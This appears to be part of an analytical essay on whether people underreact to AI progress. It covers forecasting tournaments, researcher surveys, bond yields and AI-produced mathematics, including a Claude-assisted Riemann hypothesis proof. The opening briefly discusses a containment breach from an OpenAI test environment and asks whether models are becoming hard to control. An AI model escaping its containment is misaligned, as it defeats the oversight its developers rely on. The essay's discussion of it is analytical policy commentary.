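The breach directly caused a temporary pause, an inquiry, a lawsuit, a hearing and one or two bills. The responses most likely to last had started before the breach, which largely fits the research on focusing events.

The shortfall was mainly in action, above all binding action that would apply to every company, rather than in attention. The White House responded within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and senators from both parties were still asking about the breach ten weeks later. People at the laboratories and some legislators changed their beliefs, and the public was already worried.

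It is too early to call this a failure of Congress as a whole. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though it had debated the subject since the 1970s. Seventeen months after the Hugging Face breach is December 2027. Better evidence also had more effect than the third view would predict. Hawley opened his investigation two weeks after the August reports, citing "new, disturbing evidence."

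Some of the inaction may also have been reasonable. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the kind of test environment OpenAI used is notoriously insecure. Someone who sees the breach as an ordinary security lapse would want better containment and monitoring, and could think a general slowdown excessive. The later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta make the problem look more widespread, but careless containment could explain those too.

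That excuse doesn't apply to reporting. Requiring large companies to tell the government about incidents like this one would cost them very little, so it would be worth doing even if the chance of a catastrophe were small. It would be equally useful whether the incidents are caused by poor security or by models that are becoming hard to control. Moran's bill was ready in June, before anyone outside the two companies had heard of the breach, but PolicyRisk still lists it only as introduced.

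## Whether forecasters underestimate AI progress

Forecasts are the best record of what people believed about AI before they knew the outcome, because they are dated and anyone can score them later. They can therefore test the common claim that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect", as Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. If the claim is true, it favours the view that observers misjudge the evidence over the view that they were right to wait.

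### Two contests that began before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI systems' best scores on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022, but Google's model Minerva scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57%, but the best score was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate tampering.

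The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022, the month Minerva appeared, and ran until October. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, 169 people took part. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in a subject such as AI or pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four of the results, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

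| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world affairs, but here they gave the results less than half the probability that the experts did.

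The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000. A general tendency to expect too little change therefore can't explain both these errors and the underestimates of AI progress.

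Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is weak evidence about the best way to forecast AI, because the comparison covered all 38 questions, and many of those concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules.

### What a low forecast proves

An event given a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone can't show that the superforecasters were wrong. Low forecasts were also common among well-informed people. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a disagreement with Yudkowsky about the same question. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected much more sudden progress, committed to at least 16%. If those were the two sides of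 the argument, the evidence available in 2022 probably didn't warrant a forecast near 50%.

Four misses together are stronger evidence than one. Suppose each percentage in the table is the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' chance of getting all four would be

*0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003*

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it would be about 1 in 500. But the results were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all of them. At the other extreme, every possible future with an Olympiad gold medal would also contain the three test scores. The chance of all four would then simply be the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The truth is somewhere between these extremes. Even on the most forgiving assumption, the superforecasters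 look badly calibrated about AI, while the experts might just have been unlucky.

Whether a bad forecast is also an underreaction depends on what the forecaster could have known. The case for underreaction is strongest for the MATH benchmark. Anyone who made a forecast after June 2022 could have known that the best score had risen from 7% to 50% in a year, and that professional forecasters had just failed to predict this. The case is weaker for the Olympiad, which requires complete written proofs. In 2022, developers had not yet released models that reason at length before answering, the kind that reached the gold standard three years later.

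### A survey that came closer

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for a general audience, ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts with what happened. The last column of the table gives the forecast rise divided by the actual rise, so a number below 1 means the forecasters underestimated the rise.

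| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
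| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | about 7 |

Five of the seven forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of seven would be too low about 23% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a general bias.

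Some of the larger errors came from the figures AI Digest supplied. It told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. The revenue figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have taken this to about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

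The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may have a similar cause. Some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its new model, o3. AI Digest later excluded that score because the model had five attempts at each problem, and put the best single-attempt score that December at 62%.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI counted all three ratings as having risen.

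The forecast for public concern about AI was the furthest off. These respondents were worried themselves, and they seem to have expected a year of rapid progress to worry many more people. Very few Americans named AI in Gallup's monthly poll on the country's most important problem. Other polls found that most Americans wanted AI to go more slowly, but people can worry about AI and still put prices or immigration first, and elected politicians will notice that ranking.

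AI Digest found its respondents through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The 2022 tournament had a much wider range of participants, many with no special interest in AI.

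The two groups also faced different tasks. The tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed, while AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead, after watching two years of rapid progress. Any of these differences could explain why the second group did better. Enthusiasm is probably not the main reason, because survey respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

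### Before and after o3

On 20 December 2024, three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) separates forecasts submitted before and after the announcement. The median earlier forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3's reported score passed it a year early.

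Later respondents gave higher forecasts, but this was almost unavoidable, because nobody who accepted OpenAI's figure could sensibly forecast a best score below 24%. Forecasts for RE-Bench are more informative, because the best score on it barely changed that December. They rose too, so respondents evidently took o3 as a sign of faster progress in general.

The published medians also give a rough idea of whether the later respondents, who had seen the demonstration, gave high enough forecasts. The overall median was 40%. More than half of the early respondents were below 24%, so more than half of the later ones must have been at or above 40%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the later respondents were about right or a little too high.

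This is one of the few cases with forecasts of the same quantity from just before and just after a demonstration, and they show no sign of the slow updating that psychologists find in the laboratory. The test is imperfect because different people answered before and after, and those who replied late may have been more excited by the news. The demonstration also made o3 look better than the released version, which scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

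### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers as a whole also changed their expectations after ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. About 700 took part in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for human-level performance fell by one to five decades in the fourteen months between those two surveys.

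The range is so wide because the survey includes two versions of the question, one about machines that outperform people at every task and the other about the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), shows that the median moved from 2060 to 2047 for outperforming people at every task, and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation.

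It is hard to see why full automation should come 69 years after machines can do everything better than people, even allowing for slow adoption. Small changes of wording can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, as much as the answer to the first question moved between surveys. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. So 2047 is only a rough estimate of what researchers believed.

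The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions each time. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task fell from 38 years away to 24. Part of that drop might be due to recruiting from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of two, but its size is still hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists ignore new evidence.

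They may still have moved too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points to the December 2024 survey, which asked when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Todd cites OpenAI's September 2026 solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported followed in November.

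### Asking the same people twice

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which returns to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This avoids comparing different groups. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first question that the institute asked the panel twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

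The panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. A 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), an 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and a 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

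These changes are modest, and they hide a lot of disagreement. About three-quarters of panellists stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. There is no agreed way to work out how far a new model should move the average on this scale. But the superforecasters, who had been the most cautious about AI in 2022, moved almost twice as far as the experts.

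Another question from the same survey has a clearer answer. It asked about a stricter version of METR's measure of task length, which requires success 80% of the time instead of 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while panellists were still answering, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

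The experts' forecast was close to a careful extrapolation of the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, which over the remaining eight and a half months means one about every seven months, the rate METR had estimated in March 2025. So the experts allowed for exponential growth. Their main mistake was not expecting growth to speed up, which it had already begun to do.

Their forecast for later years is harder to defend. The median expert did not expect a model to manage eight-hour tasks at the 80% level until 2030. That is another 1.2 doublings after the end of 2026, spread over three or four years, so the experts in effect expected each doubling to take roughly two and a half to three years, about four or five times as long as before. They may have had good reasons, such as limits on computing power, or doubts that METR could measure such long tasks. The median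 superforecaster said 2028.

An earlier round of the panel, in November and December 2025, shows how a small test can exaggerate a forecasting error. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently five years early. A reader commented that the section contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

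The five solved problems are unlikely to be pure luck. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of 15 only about 5% of the time. But forecasters were predicting the best score among models from several companies, so the chance of a lucky result is higher than that.

### What repeated errors show

A good way to detect underreaction is to compare how forecasters revise their forecasts with how wrong they turn out to be afterwards. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed a version of this test for forecasts of inflation in 2015. Suppose a panel forecasts a score of 20%, then sees a demonstration that warrants 40%, but moves only to 30%. It has revised its forecast by 10 points, and on average the result will be another 10 points higher. If forecasters always make a share *w* of the warranted change, then on average

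*remaining error = revision × (1 − w) ÷ w*

When *w* is one half, the remaining error is as large as the revision, and when *w* is 1, the error averages zero. If a forecaster overreacts, *w* is above 1 and results tend to fall short of the revised forecast. One low forecast can't distinguish these cases, but a long series can, because if the forecaster underreacts, results will keep exceeding the forecasts even after they are revised upward.

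The FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 are consistent with a *w* of about 1, since forecasters revised sharply upward and ended up with almost no error. The MATH forecasts suggest a lower value, because people in the 2022 tournament could see how far the previous forecasts had fallen short and still gave the eventual score a low probability. Two cases with different forecasters are far too few to estimate *w*, but the panel will eventually allow a proper test if it keeps asking the same people the same questions.

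However, a group can update too slowly because some members haven't noticed new evidence, even if no one who saw it misjudged it. If only half the panel has seen a new result, the average forecast will move only half as far as it should, even if everyone who saw the result responded perfectly.

In his October 2026 scorecard, Todd makes the strongest case that nearly everyone has underestimated the speed of AI progress. He joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panellists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd cites an estimate of $100 billion for July.

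He gives two reasons for his own misses. First, he had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Second, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was sensible, but it meant these forecasts would all be too low if the faster trend continued, as it did, or all too high if progress slowed again.

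Many of the misses since 2024 may therefore reflect a single error. Ten independent forecasts, each with an even chance of being too low, will all be too low about once in 1,000 times, but if all ten depend on whether one trend continues, that will happen half the time. The measurements also overlap. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's work on the length of tasks. A forecaster who was wrong about METR's measure will therefore look wrong on many of these results.

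Some forecasters have overestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project made many specific predictions in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd likewise found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

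The same group was then surprised by how fast AI was progressing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. In August, the most bullish member of the group had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought AI would probably be able to do this in 2027. Forecasters who overestimate the pace one year and underestimate it the next don't have a fixed bias, though the second change may have been an overreaction to a single uncertain estimate.

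Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have been more accurate than forecasts of its test scores, with revenue the main exception. Todd and most other forecasters expected little visible effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. This fits the argument that AI capabilities spread slowly. It also means that someone could have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics without making a bad decision about their job or savings.

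The forecasts that were too low also come from only five years. Nearly six in ten of the computer scientists polled in 1972 were too optimistic about human-level AI, so the typical error has changed direction at least once in the field's history. The record since 2021 supports a narrower claim than Grey and Segerie's, that most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers. People who followed the field closely and forecast only a year ahead have done much better.

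### What bond prices suggest

Investors usually have more to lose from being wrong than survey respondents do, because their money is at stake. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for signs that investors believe in transformative AI in the US government bond market, which has no direct connection with AI companies. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

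The yield on a bond is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. In standard theory, long-term yields should rise if investors come to expect either an AI boom or human extinction, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. Greater uncertainty should push yields down, because it makes people save more as a precaution.

Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. On a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a drop of 0.1 points raises the price by nearly 3%. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had brought forward their date for general AI around the time of each release. The drop was concentrated around the releases where they had.

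*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up study, treats the direction of the change as a puzzle. It would be strange if good news about AI made investors expect less growth. Yet the simplest model, taken at face value, implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points.

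Yields could also fall for other reasons. AI might shift income towards wealthy people, who save more of it and so bid up the price of safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields need not mean that investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Kung and his colleagues the view that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return.

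The researchers checked that the result did not depend on any three releases, and compared it with what happens around central bank meetings and other scheduled news. Even so, the size of the effect is suspicious. Thirty releases that each permanently lowered long-term yields by 0.1 percentage points would have lowered them by about 3 points in total. But the yield on thirty-year government bonds was higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Other forces may have pushed yields up by more than 3 points, but it seems more likely that the effects overlapped, faded or were smaller than estimated.

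If the finding holds up, it is evidence that investors change their expectations in response to new models. It is harder to tell whether they change them enough, because economists disagree about which way yields should move, let alone how far. The timing hints that investors don't react slowly. If they did, yields would keep drifting in the same direction long after each release, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields seemed to start falling before it, perhaps because some outside experts already had access to the models.

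## How much one success says about the next

Most of the forecasts since 2021 that proved too low concerned tasks with checkable answers. The first two explanations for muted reactions differ on whether a success at one such task should change expectations about others. People who think observers misjudge the evidence usually treat a success as evidence about AI in general, while those who think observers were right to wait treat it as evidence about that task alone. Either view can be right, because some demonstrations provide much more evidence about other tasks than others do.

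### What makes a demonstration informative

A success is most informative about other tasks when someone named the milestone in advance, the method is general, and the developer did not pick the result from many attempts.

Picking is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose an observer has two hypotheses about a new AI system. Either it is broadly good at research mathematics and solves 40% of the well-known problems it tries, or it is good only at a certain kind of problem and solves 5%. Someone names one problem in advance, and the system solves it. The likelihood ratio in favour of broad ability is

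*0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8*

Now suppose the developer tries 50 problems and announces only that the system solved one of the famous ones. A broadly capable system would almost certainly solve at least one of the 50, but the chance that the narrow system would is also high:

*1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%*

The ratio drops to about 1.1, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of broad ability. The developer could fix this by publishing the failures too, because readers could then distinguish a system that solves 20 of 50 problems from one that solves two.

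Naming a milestone in advance helps for the same reason. If people decide only afterwards which problems were important, the system has had many chances to succeed at one. Naming the milestone first also protects against the AI effect, because people who have said what would impress them can't easily change the standard later.

But reaching a named milestone isn't enough to predict success on other tasks. Chess was such a milestone, and IBM played Kasparov in public, where it could not have hidden a defeat. Deep Blue's victory still had little bearing on other tasks because its method was not general. Developers with a general method can quickly try it elsewhere.

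AI developers announced many mathematical results in 2026, but they varied widely in how much they disclosed about how they got them. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI systems' answers to a set of ten problems called First Proof. Seven of the ten problems got a passing grade. This is good evidence because the developers could not choose the problems, but the figure combines the answers of four systems, so it overstates how well each one did.

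In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems from an unreleased version of its model Astra. It put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes failed attempts. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems OpenAI tried. If so, and if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was at least $40,000 at the 5% rate, or $200,000 at 1%. That is still cheap, but the success rate is a better guide than the cost to whether Astra would solve an eleventh problem.

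A much larger release that autumn made the success rate clearer. On 6 October OpenAI posted papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions was about 6%. It withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) notes that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A reader in October could therefore conclude that the method worked in most areas of mathematics but still failed on more than nine in ten of the problems it tried.

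### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version of the hypothesis about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1 ÷ ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The sum of these probabilities up to n predicts the number of primes up to n. The hypothesis is that the true number never differs from this prediction by much more than √n. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than predicted, which is well within the square root of a million, 1,000.

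On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it with Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He did not publish a readable paper with it.

The organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein,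 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length, which gives some idea of who did what. Alpöge had found a simple setting in which two ideas worked well together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

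Alpöge's main example concerns a known proof of a similar hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. That proof depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have about √X links for a sum of length X, or about 1,000 links for a sum over the first million numbers. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

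### What people expected

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasts pointed to a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they pointed to about 2035. Mowshowitz warns that many of these forecasts were stale because people often enter a date and never revise it. He thinks people really expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still long after 2026.

Stale forecasts can hide a large change of opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters chose dates in the 2040s and stopped paying attention, while the other 40 now expect a proof next year. The median would still be in the 2040s. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

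The 2035 date is surprising because strong evidence had arrived six weeks earlier. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, with a margin of roughly n^(7/8) instead of n^(1/2). For n = 10^16, the margin is about 10^14 instead of 10^8. Nobody had previously proved a margin with any fixed power below 1. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". According to the number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

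Anyone who read Calegari's remark in October and still expected the full proof in 2035 was probably underreacting. There was a case for some caution, since mathematicians often make a breakthrough on a problem and then get stuck again for decades. But that was a reason to doubt that the proof would come within weeks, and a much weaker reason to expect a nine-year wait when AI had advanced so quickly that summer. To count the forecasters who made this mistake, someone would have to look only at the dates people entered after 6 October.

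Aaronson did better when someone asked him, at a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He cited the October result and replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. One of his readers commented that they had confidently predicted the proof many times. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a popular blog has so many readers that at least one will have predicted almost any outcome. Picking out the successful forecaster afterwards is the same mistake as picking out the successful result.

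Claude was a poor forecaster of its own success. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which it put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the Metaculus date implied about 0.8%, assuming a proof had an even chance of arriving within nine years and was equally likely to come at any time.

### Four readings of the proof

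Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives the most alarmed reading. He claims that, of all mathematical results, people had most often named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He also thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Nobody can build a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same process might soon produce material that could be used in one.

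The first claim is plausible, because the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, but it is hard to check because nobody seems to have counted how often people named each possible warning sign. The second claim matters more and is less certain. Some AI research is easy to test, such as making a program run faster. But testing a new way of training large models may take weeks and a great deal of money, and the result may still be unclear. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI will speed up some parts of AI research, and weaker evidence that it will speed up the rest.

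In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) compares the proof to move 37, the most famous move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, then realised it was excellent and that hardly any human would have played it. Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

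The comparison implies that the AI had an original idea and also worked through a long argument. Alpöge's story about the chain of theta lifts supports this. But Go players could see within hours that move 37 had worked, and could study why. Very few people yet understand the ideas in the Riemann proof, so the evidence of originality is mostly the word of one mathematician, who works for the company that made Claude.

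In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede are unimpressed for a different reason. They argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. A mathematician who reads an ordinary proof can check it without trusting anyone else and use its ideas on other problems, but nobody can do either with 17 million lines of code.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will generalise. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and that the work relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he considers an amazing use of brute force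 that led to little else.

### Value to mathematics and evidence of ability

These commentators are partly answering different questions. De Toffoli and Duede are asking how much the proof is worth to mathematicians, while Marcus and Yudkowsky are mainly asking what it shows about AI. If someone published a clear 100-page version next year, the proof would become far more valuable to mathematicians, but Claude's contribution in November would be just as impressive as it was before. If Alpöge admitted that every important idea was his, the theorem would be just as true and useful, but it would be much weaker evidence of what AI can do.

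Much of the anger among mathematicians in the autumn was about value and good manners. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it and credit the ideas it uses, and that OpenAI did neither properly in its October papers. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, found this a strange objection to a theorem. One can accept all of Huiberts's criticism and still think that a system able to produce the papers is extraordinary.

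Calegari separates his view of what mathematics is for from his forecast of what AI will do. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), written under his blogging name, he tells his students that the goal is understanding, and that mathematics isn't a race to prove things by pressing buttons. He also expects many results of similar importance if AI improves as much next year as it did last year.

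The proof's length is relevant to both questions, because it makes the proof hard to use and might suggest that AI is better at grinding through an argument than at finding a short one. Marcus gives the length as 250,000 pages, the figure in Alpöge's announcement. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke, put the real length at about 60,000 pages and said most of it was probably unnecessary. Rubinstein's page already lists a shortened proof dated 25 November, as well as a 265-page guide he wrote with the help of several AI models. The guide is far from finished, since it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. Aaronson thinks it will take mathematicians years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

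Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance was important. Calegari assumes that Alpöge's success came partly from skill and partly from access to better models and more computing power, but can't tell how much each contributed. Most of the October results needed only one prompt, however, so AI can solve many open problems with very little help. The weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis was an exception. Leech and colleagues report that this result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they suspect it took far more computing. The hardest problems may therefore still require either an expert or a lot of money.

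His point about Lean is stronger. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains more than two million lines of mathematics, which a large community wrote over several years. A developer can use Lean to check millions of attempted proofs and train a model on the ones that work, but nobody can check a business plan or a new drug that way. This is a good reason not to expect equally fast progress in every field. The point matters less if Lean is needed only to confirm an answer after the model has found it. In August, OpenAI's model found its ten arguments, people turned them into manuscripts, and only then did the model translate them into Lean.

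The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of his case. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, had already used it in September. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him calling OpenAI's solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fairly describes how it feels to be overtaken, but it is a poor basis for predicting that nothing else will follow, because the models that prove theorems are much more general than Deep Blue was.

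Marcus also notes that Anthropic's share price hardly moved in after-hours trading. This is weak evidence about ability, because investors care about future profits and a theorem about prime numbers has little direct commercial use.

The table applies the criteria to four demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Named in advance | General method | Picked from many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | No | No |
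| Ten problems, August 2026 | No | Yes, within mathematics | Yes, with an unknown success rate |
| 372 problems, October 2026 | Mostly no | Yes, within mathematics | Yes, with a success rate of about 9% |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Yes | Partly: a general model, but with expert guidance and Lean | Perhaps; Anthropic may have tried other famous problems |

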